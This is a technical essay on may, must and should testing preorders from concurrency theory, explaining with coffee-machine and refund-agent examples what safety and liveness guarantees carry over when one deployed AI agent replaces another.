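# May and must testing preorders, and what they can guarantee about a learned policy

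## What it means for one agent's behaviour to contain another's

May testing and must testing are two ways of comparing systems by the tests they pass. *Testing Equivalences for Processes* (De Nicola and Hennessy, 1984) introduced them for programs that run side by side and exchange messages. What such a program does can depend on the timing of its neighbours, so the paper describes it by its responses to tests rather than by a table of inputs and outputs. A system *may* pass a test if at least one run of the system with the test succeeds, and *must* pass it if every run does. Each notion gives an ordering of systems. If a company has tested one agent, A, at length and wants to replace it with another, B, these orderings can help determine which of A's test results hold for B without new tests.

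A new language model often preserves less of the old one's behaviour than the operator expects. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang and Hsu (2026) studied operators who swap the model under an agent and reload the same persona, memory and rules. In 5,760 compliance-testing runs, across 12 regulated domains and three open-weight models, only some swaps changed the agent's behaviour significantly. Asking the models did not reveal the differences, because all of them claimed full compliance while their decisions under pressure differed. A behaviour can also disappear in one version and return in a later one. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Opus (4, 4.1 and 4.5) dropped every test function from Rust code, and version 4.6 kept all 28. Claude Haiku 3 kept all the doctests in Python code (usage examples that double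 as checks), Haiku 3.5 removed them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all.

A new version of a model can have a better average score than the old one and still fail on inputs the old one handled correctly. *Alteron* (2026) presents a tool for comparing successive versions of text classifiers. The tool flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, and some new versions did better overall but failed more often on inputs where the decision should have stayed the same. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studies models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search query, and counts a regression wherever the older model agreed with the human label and the newer one does not. The regression rate between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 was 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another. This evidence suggests that new versions shift their decision boundaries "rather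 than strictly subsuming past capabilities". Operators would like to rely on subsumption, which testing theory defines exactly.

### Processes and tests

A process is a system described by its states and the actions it can take. The usual model is a labelled transition system, which consists of a set of states, a set of action labels, and a list of possible steps of the form "from this state, this action leads to that state". Van Glabbeek (2010), in *The Coarsest Precongruences Respecting Safety and Liveness Properties*, distinguishes visible actions from internal steps. The environment can observe a visible action and can influence whether it happens. It can neither observe nor influence internal steps, which all carry the same label, τ (tau), because there is no need to tell them apart. A trace is a sequence of visible actions that the process can perform, with the internal steps left out.

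For an agent that handles refunds, the visible actions might be asking for an order number, issuing a refund and handing the case to a human. Any computation between them would be internal. This division is a modelling decision, and it limits what later comparisons can show. For instance, the model leaves out real time, so no comparison built on it can distinguish two agents that differ only in how long they take.

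A test is also a process, with one extra action that signals success. We apply it by running it in parallel with the process under test. Bernardi, Férée and Lopez (2026), in *A uniform characterisation of the (a)synchronous must-preorder*, define this parallel composition with three rules. The first two let either the process or the test take an internal step while the other stays where it is. The third lets them perform matching visible actions together, one sending and the other receiving, and this joint step counts as internal to the pair. A complete run continues until no further step is possible, or for ever, and it succeeds if the test reaches a success state at any point.

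In a small example from De Nicola and Hennessy, a test takes part in an action α, then in an action β, and then reports success. The test is applied to a process that performs α and then offers either β or γ. The two perform α together. The test's next action is β, which the process offers, so they perform β together and the test succeeds.

The comparison doesn't depend on how the process works inside. *Constructive characterisations of the must-preorder for asynchrony* (Bernardi, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) treats the process as a server and the test as a client that the server has to satisfy. Its definitions need only rules for running the two together and a way to recognise success, so one can compare an OCaml server with a Java server by which Python clients each satisfies. Similarly, one can compare A and B even if they are built on entirely different models, provided they face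 the same tests through the same visible actions.

### Why the comparison needs a direction

An operator who replaces agent A with agent B needs B to be at least as good as A. Equivalence, where A and B pass exactly the same tests, is too strict for this purpose. People usually replace an agent because they want a better one, and equivalence would disqualify B for passing a single test that A failed. Van Glabbeek (2019), in *Reward Testing Equivalences for Processes*, writes P ⊑ Q, read "P is below Q", when "it will never harm to replace P by Q".

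A relation like this is a preorder if it is reflexive (every process is below itself) and transitive (if P is below Q and Q is below R, then P is below R). Every preorder yields an equivalence, under which two processes are equivalent when each is below the other. De Nicola and Hennessy call preorders "more primitive than equivalences", and they break their own equivalence down into the may preorder and the must preorder.

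The direction of the comparison makes a measurable difference. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, reverting a successful upgrade to the older model could cause substantially more regressions than the upgrade had. Transitivity matters to anyone who upgrades repeatedly, because if each version is above the one before it, the newest is also above the first, and nobody has to compare those two directly. But a failure between two successive versions doesn't show that the newest falls short of the first. Haiku 3.5 lost the doctests, yet Haiku 4.5 treats them as Haiku 3 did.

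Directional comparisons already appear in AI governance. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI should publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this reduces risk, except for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". The words "or safer" make the comparison directional, but "similarly" keeps it from being a preorder, which must be transitive. In a long chain of models, each similarly safe to the one before, the last can be much less safe than the first.

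### Two kinds of choice

The same test on the same process can succeed in one run and fail in the next, because a choice in the process or the test can be resolved differently each time. It matters whether the model assigns probabilities to the outcomes of that choice.

A nondeterministic choice has no probability attached to it. *Operational methods in semantics* (Amadio, 2025) gives the example of a drinks machine that decides internally whether to deliver coffee or tea. It might deliver coffee half the time, only on Tuesdays, or never, and the model allows all of these. A machine that offers both drinks and lets the customer pick is a different process, because the environment controls the choice.

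A probabilistic choice has stated probabilities. If the machine flips a fair coin and delivers coffee on heads, a customer who wants coffee gets it with probability 1/2, and over many independent visits about half the cups will be coffee. We can make no such prediction for the first machine.

Many systems mix probabilistic and nondeterministic choice. Amadio analyses the dining philosophers, who sit in a ring with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours and need two chopsticks to eat. Each philosopher flips a coin to decide whether to reach left or right first, and puts the first chopstick back if the second is not there. The coin flip is a probabilistic choice, while the order in which the philosophers act is nondeterministic. A scheduler (a rule that settles every nondeterministic choice) has to fix that order before anyone can calculate a probability. Amadio proves that under every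 scheduler, with probability 1, at least one philosopher will eventually be able to eat, though others may starve.

A language-model agent also mixes probabilistic and nondeterministic choice. Sampling gives each possible next word a probability, but no probability is given for what the user will type next. The 1984 testing preorders cover only nondeterministic choice.

### Safety and liveness

Much of what an operator wants to carry over from A to B is either a safety property or a liveness property. A safety property holds when something bad never happens. Van Glabbeek's 2010 paper defines such a property by a set of forbidden finite sequences of visible actions. A process has the property if none of its traces is in the set, so one finite run is enough to show a violation. For the refund agent, the set might contain every sequence in which a refund occurs with no earlier request for an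 order number.

A liveness property, such as "every case ends in a refund or a handover", holds when something good eventually happens. Every complete run must begin with a sequence from a set of satisfactory ones. An unfinished run cannot refute the property, because the good thing may still happen.

A process that does nothing satisfies every safety property that any process can satisfy. It is also useless, so any sensible standard for replacing one process with another has to include some liveness requirement.

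### Two readings of "contain"

"A contains B" can mean that A can do everything B can do. It can also mean that A runs beside B and restricts it, which is closer to what a security engineer would mean.

A second kind of parallel composition, which van Glabbeek takes from the process language CSP, gives the restricting sense a precise definition. Both partners must perform any action in a chosen set of visible actions together. If "issue refund" is in the set and A refuses to take part until it has seen an order number, B cannot issue a refund before then. B can still perform actions outside the set without A.

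The two senses are linked when the set covers every visible action, because the pair can then perform only those sequences that A and B could each perform alone, so its behaviour lies within A's. But this also means the pair can get stuck if A blocks the only action B offers. A shield around a learned policy restricts it in roughly this way. From here on, "A contains B" means that B's behaviour lies within A's, except where the subject is such a component.

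### What carries over from A to B

The first transfer rule concerns safety. If B is below A in the may preorder, then anything A can never do, B can never do either. Take a test whose success signal is an alarm that goes off when the agent issues an unauthorised refund. Because B is below A, A may pass every test that B may pass, so if some run of B could set off the alarm, some run of A could too. Therefore, if no run of A can set it off, no run of B can.

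The rule for liveness uses the must preorder, with the roles of A and B swapped. If A is below B in the must preorder, then B must pass every test that A must pass. The success signal now marks something good, so B always achieves whatever A always achieves.

To help readers remember the directions, Amadio treats A as a specification and B as its implementation. The may condition defines the implementation's "rights", since B can do nothing that A cannot, and the must condition defines its "duties".

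B can satisfy the may condition but fail the must condition. Suppose machine A takes a coin and then lets the customer choose coffee or tea, while machine B takes the coin and selects the drink internally. The machines have the same traces, so B is below A in the may preorder, and replacing A with B preserves every safety property. But a customer who will accept only coffee always gets it from A and only sometimes from B. However, Amadio shows that if A cannot take internal steps forever, then A being below B in the must preorder implies that B is below A in the may preorder, so a single must comparison establishes both conditions.

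Both rules start from a fact about all of A's runs. A log of a thousand good runs is evidence for such a fact but doesn't prove it. If A once handled a difficult case well, neither rule implies that B can. The rules also require that the preorder holds, which is a claim about every possible test. Bernardi and colleagues note that proving it from the definition would mean examining infinitely many clients, so researchers look for an equivalent condition on the processes themselves. Van Glabbeek proves a simple condition for safety, which is that all safety properties carry over from A to B exactly when every finite trace of B is also a trace of A. The must preorder is harder to characterise. Bernardi, Férée and Lopez count at least four characterisations in the literature, depending on how processes communicate, and give one machine-checked proof that covers all those settings.

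Their paper also shows that the ordering of processes depends on which tests are allowed. Removing tests can only make it easier for one process to be below another, and with no tests every process is below every other. Their example is a "copy-cat" process that reads a value from a channel and writes it back. If a test must wait until another process receives its message, it can distinguish the copy-cat from a process that does nothing, because only the copy-cat receives the message. If messages go into a shared buffer and the sender never waits, no test can distinguish the two.

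## The original may and must preorders on three coffee machines

De Nicola and Hennessy call two processes equivalent if every test has the same possible results on both. The may preorder compares processes only by whether each test can succeed, and the must preorder only by whether each test can fail to succeed.

### From runs to result sets

The 1984 definitions start with a set of states, some of which count as success states. Running a test o on a process p gives a set of computations, each a finite or infinite sequence of states. De Nicola and Hennessy apply these definitions to CCS (the Calculus of Communicating Systems), a small notation for processes that communicate through matching actions. In CCS, a computation is a complete run of the test and the process in parallel, and a success state is one in which the test can perform ω, the action that signals success.

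The result set R(o, p) contains ⊤ if at least one computation succeeds, and ⊥ if at least one does not. There is always at least one computation, so the result set is {⊤}, {⊥} or {⊤, ⊥}. The process may pass the test if the set contains ⊤, and it must pass the test if the set is exactly {⊤}.

A run can fail to reach success by getting stuck or by going on forever. Either one puts ⊥ in the result set, so you can't tell from the results alone which happened.

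The scheme also covers ordinary programs that read a natural number and either halt with a number as output or run forever. For each pair of numbers n and m, the test O(n, m) runs the program on n and succeeds if it halts with output m. If a program always halts with 9 on input 3, the result set for O(3, 9) is {⊤}. If it sometimes loops instead, the result set is {⊤, ⊥}.

### Three ways to order the result sets

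Success is better than no success, so ⊥ is below ⊤. But to compare processes, we have to order sets of results, and there is more than one reasonable way to do that. De Nicola and Hennessy use three orderings from the theory of powerdomains, which extends an ordering of single values to sets of values.

- The Hoare ordering ignores ⊥ wherever ⊤ is also possible. It treats {⊤} and {⊤, ⊥} as equal and places both above {⊥}.
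- The Smyth ordering treats any possibility of ⊥ as catastrophic. It treats {⊥} and {⊤, ⊥} as equal and places both below {⊤}.
- The Egli-Milner ordering keeps all three sets apart, with {⊥} at the bottom, {⊤, ⊥} in the middle and {⊤} at the top.

Each ordering of result sets gives an ordering of processes. P is below Q if, for every test, P's result set is below Q's. The Hoare ordering gives the may preorder, and the Smyth ordering gives the must preorder. Under the Egli-Milner ordering, P is below Q exactly when it is below Q in both the may and must preorders.

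Van Glabbeek states the Hoare and Smyth orderings for any ordered collection of results. In the Hoare ordering, a set S is below a set T if, for every result in S, some result in T is at least as good. In the Smyth ordering, S is below T if every result in T is at least as good as some result in S. When the only results are ⊤ and ⊥, the Hoare ordering compares the best results in the two sets, and the Smyth ordering compares the worst. The same rules apply when the results are probabilities of success.

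De Nicola and Hennessy compare the may preorder to partial correctness and the must preorder to total correctness. A program is partially correct if every answer it gives is right, and totally correct if it also always halts. Suppose P always halts with the square of its input. If P is below Q in the must preorder, then Q must pass the test O(n, n²) for every n, as P does, so Q is totally correct. If Q is below P in the may preorder, then Q can output only what P can output, so any answer Q gives is right, but Q might never give one. Partial correctness is a safety property, and even here the may preorder guarantees it only from the higher program to the lower one.

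### The machines and two tests

Van Glabbeek illustrates the difference between may and must with three coffee machines. The action c dispenses coffee, τ is an internal step, a dot means "and then", and a plus sign means a choice.

- C1 = τ takes an internal step and stops. It never makes coffee.
- C2 = τ.c + τ chooses internally between making coffee and stopping.
- C3 = τ.c takes an internal step and then makes coffee.

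The coffee test succeeds when coffee arrives. With C1 coffee never arrives, so the result set is {⊥}. With C3 every complete run ends in coffee, so the result set is {⊤}. With C2 some complete runs end in coffee and others don't, so the result set is {⊥, ⊤}.

We also need a test that succeeds unless it accepts coffee. De Nicola and Hennessy use tests of this kind in their proofs. Ours is τ.ω + c̄, where c̄ is the customer's side of the action c. The test can take an internal step and then succeed, or it can accept coffee and stop without success. C1 never provides coffee, so the test eventually takes its internal step and every complete run succeeds. With C2 or C3, coffee may arrive before the test takes that step, and then the run ends without success.

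| Machine | Result set for the coffee test | Result set for the no-coffee test |
|---|---|---|
| C1 (never) | {⊥} | {⊤} |
| C2 (maybe) | {⊤, ⊥} | {⊤, ⊥} |
| C3 (always) | {⊤} | {⊤, ⊥} |

Under may testing, C2 and C3 pass the coffee test and C1 does not, while all three pass the no-coffee test. No test can separate C2 from C3. C2 can do everything C3 can, so it may pass any test that C3 may pass. C3 may also pass any test that C2 may pass. If C2 made coffee in a successful run, C3 could have done the same. If C2 stopped, the test succeeded without coffee, and it can take the same steps with C3 without taking the coffee. The may preorder therefore places C1 below C2 and C3, which are equivalent.

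Under must testing, C2 is below both C1 and C3. It can behave like either of them, so C1 and C3 must pass every test that C2 must pass. In the table, C3 must pass the coffee test and C1 must pass the no-coffee test, but C2 can fail both, so neither machine is equivalent to C2. The same two tests show that C1 and C3 are incomparable.

In the must preorder, a machine that always makes coffee isn't above one that never does. The preorder quantifies over all tests, and some of them represent people who don't want coffee, such as a technician who has taken out the drip tray. C2 is at the bottom because it is unpredictable. According to De Nicola and Hennessy, one process can be below another either because it is more nondeterministic or because it leaves something undefined that the other defines.

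The proof systems for may and must testing share most of their axioms, but the must system adds τX + τY ⊑ X and the may system adds X ⊑ τX + τY. An internal choice between X and Y is therefore below X for must testing and above X for may testing. C2 is an internal choice between the behaviours of C1 and C3, so its place in each preorder follows from these axioms. Both systems are complete, meaning they can prove every true comparison, but only with an induction rule that has infinitely many premises. CCS can simulate Turing machines, so no program could list all the true comparisons.

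Both preorders also hold inside larger systems. Suppose P is below Q and we run each of them next to a third process R. Testing P and R together with a test o amounts to testing P alone with a larger test made of R and o. P is below Q for all tests, including this one, so P with R is below Q with R. An operator who has compared two components therefore doesn't have to repeat the comparison for every system that contains them.

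### Safety, liveness and Lamport's objection

A test expresses a liveness property if ω signals something good, and a safety property if ω signals something bad, as in the alarm for unauthorised refunds. P is below Q in the must preorder exactly when Q has every such liveness property that P has. Q is below P in the may preorder exactly when Q has every such safety property that P has.

Suppose c means spilling boiling water. Then C1 is safe but C2 and C3 are unsafe, so it is reasonable for the preorder to treat them as equivalent to each other.

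Van Glabbeek explains the reversal by swapping the two results, so that a run that reaches ω counts as ⊥ and a run that avoids it counts as ⊤. The must preorder for the swapped results is the reverse of the original may preorder. In this sense safety is also a "must" notion, because every run must avoid the disaster. The may preorder for the swapped results would rank C2 above C3 because C2 might not spill the water, but van Glabbeek considers that a weak argument for C2.

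The link between must testing and liveness depends on what counts as a liveness property. In the 2010 paper, van Glabbeek requires that one can recognise the good thing after finitely many visible actions. The more common definition, by Alpern and Schneider, requires that no finite sequence of actions rules the property out. "From some point on, every visible action is g" meets only Alpern and Schneider's definition, because no finite sequence of actions confirms it. "The first visible action is a" meets van Glabbeek's definition but not theirs, because any other first action rules it out. The properties that meet both definitions are enough to give the must preorder, so the choice of definition matters less than one might expect.

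Without the reversal, the may preorder preserves possibility properties, which hold when something good might happen. In *Proving Possibility Properties*, Lamport (1998) asks why anyone would prove that a user can press q and that a q can then appear on the screen. It should be enough to prove that no q appears unless someone types it (safety) and that a typed q eventually appears (liveness). In a note on the paper, Lamport discusses the claim that a bank customer should be able to withdraw money from a cash machine. Withdrawing money is possible even without an account, if a meteorite hits the machine. The customer actually wants to receive the money after pressing the right buttons, which is a liveness property.

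The coffee machines support Lamport's objection, because someone who wants coffee cares a great deal about the difference between C2 and C3, and may testing cannot express it. Van Glabbeek accepts this point but keeps the may preorder because, read in reverse, it preserves safety properties. Lamport's argument does not affect that use.

In the same note, Lamport complains that process algebras (notations such as CCS) can typically express safety but not liveness. He says their users therefore exclude do-nothing implementations by requiring bisimulation, under which the implementation must allow every behaviour the specification allows. This complaint doesn't apply to must testing. If the specification guarantees coffee, a do-nothing machine fails the coffee test, but an implementation can still drop behaviours that the specification only permits.

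Lamport does find one use for possibility properties, checking the model itself. Suppose a mistake in our model of a coffee machine and its customer prevents the customer from ever inserting a coin. "No coffee without a coin" and "every coin is followed by coffee" are then both true, but only because no coin is ever inserted. Trying to prove that the customer can insert a coin would expose the mistake.

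### May testing as inclusion of traces

P is below Q in the may preorder exactly when every finite trace of P is also a trace of Q. Amadio gives a short proof. For any trace s, a test can perform the matching actions in order and then report success. A process may pass this test if and only if s is one of its traces. So if P is below Q, every trace of P is also a trace of Q.

For the other direction, suppose Q has all of P's traces and some test can succeed with P. By the time the test succeeds, P has performed some trace s and the test has performed the matching actions. Q can also perform s, so the test can take the same steps with Q and succeed.

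C1 has only the empty trace. C2 and C3 both have the empty trace and the trace c, so no test can separate C2 from C3 under may testing.

### Must testing as inclusion of failures

A trace records what a process did, but not what it could have refused to do. For must testing we need that information as well. A failure of a process is a pair ⟨s, X⟩, where s is a trace and X is a set of visible actions. The process has this failure if it can perform s and reach a state in which it can take no internal step and perform no action in X. If its environment then offers only actions from X, the two are stuck. (A failure in this sense is a fact about a process, and has nothing to do with whether a test run went badly.)

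If neither process can diverge, P is below Q in the must preorder exactly when every failure of Q is also a failure of P. The standard notion of refinement in the process language CSP is the same, except that CSP also records information about divergence. *Characterising Testing Preorders for Finite Probabilistic Processes* notes that the CSP ordering and the must preorder are the same for finitely branching processes, which have only finitely many possible next steps in each state.

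C1 can refuse coffee at the start, so it has the failure ⟨empty trace, {c}⟩. C3 cannot, but it can make one coffee and then refuse to make another, so it has the failure ⟨c, {c}⟩. C2 has both failures. C2's set of failures therefore includes C1's set and C3's set, but neither of those two sets includes the other.

De Nicola and Hennessy stated the condition in terms of what a process cannot refuse. A finite set L of actions is a must-set of a process after s if, from every state the process can reach by performing s, it can go on to perform some action in L. As *Multiparty testing preorders* (2016) restates the result, the must preorder requires every must-set of P after s to be a must-set of Q after s, for each s along which P cannot diverge. Without divergence, this is equivalent to inclusion of failures, because L is not a must-set after s exactly when the process can perform s and then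 refuse everything in L.

There is a test for each choice of s and L. The test follows the process through s, and at any point before s is complete, the test can take an internal step and succeed. Once s is complete, the test succeeds only if the process performs an action in L. The coffee test is the case where s is empty and L is {c}, and the no-coffee test is the case where s is c and L is empty. For processes that cannot diverge, De Nicola and Hennessy prove that tests of this form give the same must preorder as the full range of tests. If the process has infinitely many traces, there are still infinitely many tests of this form.

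Failures also distinguish the two drinks machines that have the same traces but behave differently for the customer. The machine that selects the drink internally can take a coin and then refuse coffee, so it has the failure ⟨coin, {coffee}⟩, which the machine that lets the customer choose does not have.

Even failures leave out some of a machine's internal structure. Suppose a machine takes a coin, waits for the customer to press its only button, and then delivers coffee or tea. It chooses the drink internally, either when it receives the coin or when the customer presses the button. Amadio gives an example of this form in which the two versions are must-equivalent. Between the coin and the drink, the customer can only press the button, so no test can reveal when the machine chose.

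The extra information in failures matters only for nondeterministic processes. Amadio calls a process determinate if performing the same trace always leads to equivalent states. Two determinate processes that have the same traces and cannot diverge are also must-equivalent.

### One characterisation for synchronous and asynchronous communication

So far, a process that sends a message has had to wait for a partner to receive it. The 2026 characterisation by Bernardi and colleagues also covers asynchronous communication, where the sender carries on without waiting.

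The must preorder compares what processes offer in the states where they can be waiting after a trace s. P is below Q if, for every s along which P cannot diverge, Q cannot diverge either, and for every waiting state of Q after s, P has a waiting state after s that offers nothing that Q's state does not. This is the Smyth ordering again, applied to sets of offers, so any way in which Q can leave its partner stuck must already be possible with P.

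The definition covers asynchronous communication by counting only the offers that a test would have to wait for. A process's offer to receive a message doesn't count, because a test that sends one continues without waiting. This is why no asynchronous test can distinguish the copy-cat process from one that does nothing. When communication is synchronous, a test has to wait for every action, so every offer counts.

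Bernardi and colleagues checked the proof in the proof assistant Rocq. The proof is constructive, so a proof that P is below Q gives a procedure for turning any proof that P must pass a test into a proof that Q must pass it. They also use the characterisation to justify a common compiler optimisation that moves code shared by two branches out of both.

### Why must-refinement also preserves safety

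Q is a must-refinement of P if P is below Q in the must preorder. By definition, Q then keeps P's liveness properties. If neither process can diverge, Q also keeps P's safety properties, because every failure of Q is also a failure of P.

Let s be any trace of Q. After performing s, Q cannot take internal steps forever, so it eventually reaches a state where no internal step is possible. In that state it trivially refuses the empty set of actions, so ⟨s, ∅⟩ is a failure of Q. Every failure of Q is also a failure of P, so ⟨s, ∅⟩ is a failure of P, and P can therefore perform s. Thus every trace of Q is a trace of P, so Q is below P in the may preorder.

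We can also see this with a test that succeeds unless the process performs s. If P cannot perform s and cannot diverge, it must pass this test. Q must then pass it too, so Q cannot perform s either. Safety carries over because must testing includes tests that a process passes by not doing something.

P has every trace and every failure that Q has. The may preorder puts Q below P because it orders processes by containment of traces, while the must preorder puts P below Q because it orders them by reverse containment of failures.

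The converse does not hold. Every trace of C1 is also a trace of C3, so replacing C3 with C1 preserves every safety property, but the customer no longer gets coffee. C1 is not a must-refinement of C3 because it has the failure ⟨empty trace, {c}⟩, which C3 lacks.

Must-refinement can preserve only what the original process guaranteed. C1 is a must-refinement of C2 because C2 does not guarantee coffee. An operator who tests a replacement against a specification as loose as C2 could end up with a machine that never makes coffee. By contrast, Amadio shows that if a specification P is determinate and cannot diverge, any must-refinement of P has exactly the same traces as P.

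Van Glabbeek's 2010 results imply a stronger guarantee when the specification P cannot diverge. In general, preserving liveness properties is a weaker condition than preserving all linear-time properties, which are requirements on every complete trace. The two conditions differ only in how they treat divergence, so they coincide for P. A must-refinement of P therefore also preserves conditional properties such as "if the machine takes a coin, it eventually delivers coffee or returns the coin".

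All of this assumes that the processes cannot diverge. *A Unifying Approach to Probabilistic Testing Equivalences* (2025) gives an example of two processes, one that can either perform an action a or take internal steps for ever, and one that can only take internal steps for ever. The two are must-equivalent, even though only the first can perform a.

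## Divergence and fairness when a process may never finish

An agent calls a booking tool and, if the call fails, tries again until one succeeds. Network protocols that resend lost messages and programs that keep checking whether a resource is free do the same. Most of these loops end in practice, but a model of the loop usually contains a run in which every attempt fails, and the result of a test can depend on that run alone.

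### The retry as a nondeterministic loop

Let f be the visible action "finish". We can write the retrying agent as R = τ.R + τ.f. The first τ is a failed call, which returns the agent to the start. The second is a successful call, after which the agent performs f. The test "finishes" waits for f and then reports success.

R may pass this test, since one working call is enough. It fails the must version, because every call fails in one complete run. Its result set is {⊤, ⊥}, the same as for C2 (the coffee machine that chooses internally between making coffee and stopping) on the coffee test. Yet C2 can reach a state from which it can never make coffee, while R can still finish from any state it reaches.

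*Fair Testing* (Rensink and Vogler, 2005) defines a kind of passing that separates these cases. A process *should* pass a test if every finite run of the two together has a continuation that succeeds. R meets this condition because its next call can still work even after a thousand failures. C2 does not meet it, because no continuation brings coffee once C2 has stopped.

The condition applies after every finite run, so an agent also fails if it can reach a state from which it can no longer finish. Suppose the first call can lock the customer's account, after which every call fails. This agent is L = τ.D + τ.f, where D = τ.D loops for ever. L can finish from its initial state but not from D, so it fails the should version of the test. Rensink and Vogler use a similar pair to criticise must testing, which would accept L as a replacement for R.

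### The retry as a coin flip

Now suppose that each call works with probability 1/2, independently of the earlier ones. Let V be the probability that the test succeeds. With probability 1/2 the first call works, and with probability 1/2 the agent is back where it started, with the same probability V of success. So

V = ½V + ½,

which gives V = 1. Deng, van Glabbeek and colleagues (2011), in *Real-Reward Testing for Probabilistic Processes*, work through a loop of this form. We can also add up the rounds: ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which comes to 1023/1024 after ten calls and approaches 1. The endless run is still in the model, but it has probability 0. The same holds if each call works with any fixed probability p above 0, although the agent then needs 1/p calls on average.

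The equation can have more than one solution. For D, which only loops, the equation is V = V, which every number satisfies. Deng and colleagues define the success probability as the least solution between 0 and 1, so D's success probability is 0.

Repeated coin flips also don't guarantee success if something else decides when the agent gives up. In another of their examples, a nondeterministic choice before each flip determines whether a failure leads to another round. A scheduler that allows exactly k flips gives a success probability of 1 − 1/2ᵏ, and one that always allows another flip after a failure gives 1. The worst case is a single flip, so the guaranteed probability is 1/2. An agent whose session can end after any call is closer to this example than to the pure loop.

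The coin-flip model agrees with should testing on R for a general reason. Suppose the test and the process together have finitely many states, every possible step has a fixed positive probability, and success is reachable from every state. Then for some number of steps n and some q > 0, the pair succeeds within n steps with probability at least q, wherever it starts. The probability of no success after kn steps is therefore at most (1 − q)ᵏ, which goes to 0 as k grows.

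This argument fails with infinitely many states. Suppose error messages pile up in the agent's context, so that its kth call works with probability 1/(k+1)², which is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16. Every call still has a chance of working, so the agent should pass the test. But the probability that all the calls fail is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…, which equals 1/2.

### What classical must testing discards

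Since an endless run without success counts as a failure, a process that can diverge fails every test that has not succeeded before the process diverges, whatever else it can do. This applies even to a test that needs only one internal step to report success. A process that can diverge from the start still fails it, because in one possible run the process takes all the steps and the test never takes its own.

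Must testing cannot distinguish processes by what they do after a point where they can diverge. Van Glabbeek expresses this as an axiom. Let ΔX be a process that takes any number of internal steps, possibly forever, and behaves as X if it stops taking them. Then ΔX and ΔY are must-equivalent for every X and Y. If lookup retries are internal steps that may continue forever, an agent that issues a refund after them is must-equivalent to one that deletes the customer's account after them.

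These agents are also at the bottom of the must preorder. If an operator's current agent starts with an unlimited retry loop, every replacement is above it, so the comparison gives no information.

The strict reading is still defensible. It requires no assumption about how the choices turn out, and a program that can hang is not totally correct. If nobody knows why the calls are failing, nobody can rule out that they will all fail. But when two agents share this possibility, must testing cannot distinguish them, however else they differ.

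The should preorder, in which P is below Q if Q should pass every test that P should pass, preserves more properties, including safety properties even when the processes diverge. The argument is the same as for must testing and uses a test that succeeds unless the process performs a trace s. It no longer requires divergence-free processes, because a loop never takes away the test's chance to succeed. Rensink and Vogler also show that the should and must preorders coincide for processes without recursion, which have no loops.

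A replacement that is acceptable under should testing can still fail inside a retry loop. Suppose one tool either responds or silently gives up, and a second tool always gives up. The second should pass every test that the first should pass, because the first never guaranteed a response. But if each tool is put inside a loop that restarts it until it responds and then finishes, the loop should finish with the first tool and can never finish with the second. Rensink and Vogler fix this by also requiring the replacement to keep every trace of the original, and by adding a technical condition on initial internal steps. An operator who swaps a tool inside a retry loop therefore has to check that the new tool can still do what the old one could.

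### Which runs count as complete

We can keep must testing's definition of passing and instead change which runs count as complete. Van Glabbeek (2022), in *Just Testing*, calls a rule for this a completeness criterion. The 1984 theory uses the criterion he calls progress, which counts every endless run as complete.

Justness is a stronger assumption than progress. It requires that once a step is possible, either it eventually happens or another step uses a resource it needs. For example, two agents might run on separate machines, one looping for ever and the other with a step ready to take. A run in which only the first agent moves is complete under progress but not under justness, because the first agent never uses a resource the second one needs.

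Justness does not guarantee that R finishes. The failed call and the successful call are alternatives at the same point in the same agent, so each failure removes that opportunity to succeed, and the endless run is just. But must testing under justness can still distinguish agents by what they do after a point where they could diverge. For example, a test might be able to succeed by an internal step of its own, or instead take part in deleting the account, after which it never succeeds. The agent that retries and then issues a refund passes, because its retries cannot block the test's own step forever. The agent that retries and then deletes the account can fail. Under progress both fail, because either one can loop forever while the test takes no step.

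A fairness assumption goes further and rules out some ways of resolving choices. In *Fair Must Testing for I/O Automata*, van Glabbeek uses the weak fairness of I/O automata, a model of concurrent systems by Lynch and Tuttle. The modeller groups the steps a system controls into tasks, and a run is unfair if, from some point on, a task is always possible but never happens. If "the call works" is a task, it is possible throughout R's loop, so the endless run is unfair and R passes.

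This result changes if the model has a separate step for sending each request. No answer can arrive before the agent sends the request, so "the call works" is no longer always possible, and the endless run becomes fair. Strong fairness still rules that run out. In Rensink and Vogler's version, if a run visits a state infinitely often, it must take every step available there infinitely often. They prove that when the process and the test have finitely many states, the process passes the test under should testing exactly when every run that is fair in this sense succeeds. In general, should testing corresponds to what van Glabbeek calls full fairness, a much stronger assumption than the one in I/O automata.

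| Assumption | R finishes | R with a separate request step finishes | A second, independent agent gets to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | no | no | no |
| Justness | no | no | yes |
| Weak fairness | yes | no | yes |
| Full fairness | yes | yes | yes |

### Choosing an assumption for a deployed agent

Progress is the safest assumption when the operator knows little about the tool, or when an attacker might control it. But under this assumption, every agent with an unlimited retry loop fails. The operator can often avoid this by changing the agent. An agent that stops after ten failed calls and hands the case to a human can no longer diverge in that loop, and it can pass the must test "finishes or hands over" with no fairness assumption.

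Van Glabbeek argues that justness is better justified in applications than either progress or fairness. He also proves, for all but some models with uncountably many components, that it meets feasibility, the standard requirement that every finite run can continue into a complete one. Justness is a reasonable assumption for agents on separate machines, but it is easy to misapply if the agents share a rate limit that the model leaves out. One agent's retries could then use up every slot the other needs, and the real system could behave in a way the model excludes.

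Full fairness is a suitable assumption when failures are temporary. Rensink and Vogler apply should testing to a version of the alternating bit protocol, which resends messages over a channel that may lose them. Rejecting such a protocol because the channel might lose every message forever would be unreasonable. But if an agent keeps sending the same malformed request, it will probably get the same error every time. A model in which the next call can always work is then wrong, and should testing using that model will pass an agent that never finishes.

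Even when the assumption is true, it puts no limit on how long the agent takes. The coin-flip model gives the chance of success within ten calls, but only if the operator has a good estimate of each call's probability of success and the calls are independent. Neither is likely when a tool has gone down. I expect most operators to do better with a retry limit than with either assumption.

### Reward testing and conditional liveness

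May and must testing together still miss some differences between agents that can diverge. Van Glabbeek shows this with two processes. The first, Δ(c.g), may take internal steps forever, but if it performs c, it then offers g. The second, Δ(c + c.g), can behave the same way but may also stop after c. If c charges a customer's card and g delivers the booking, only the second agent can charge the card and then stop without delivering the booking.

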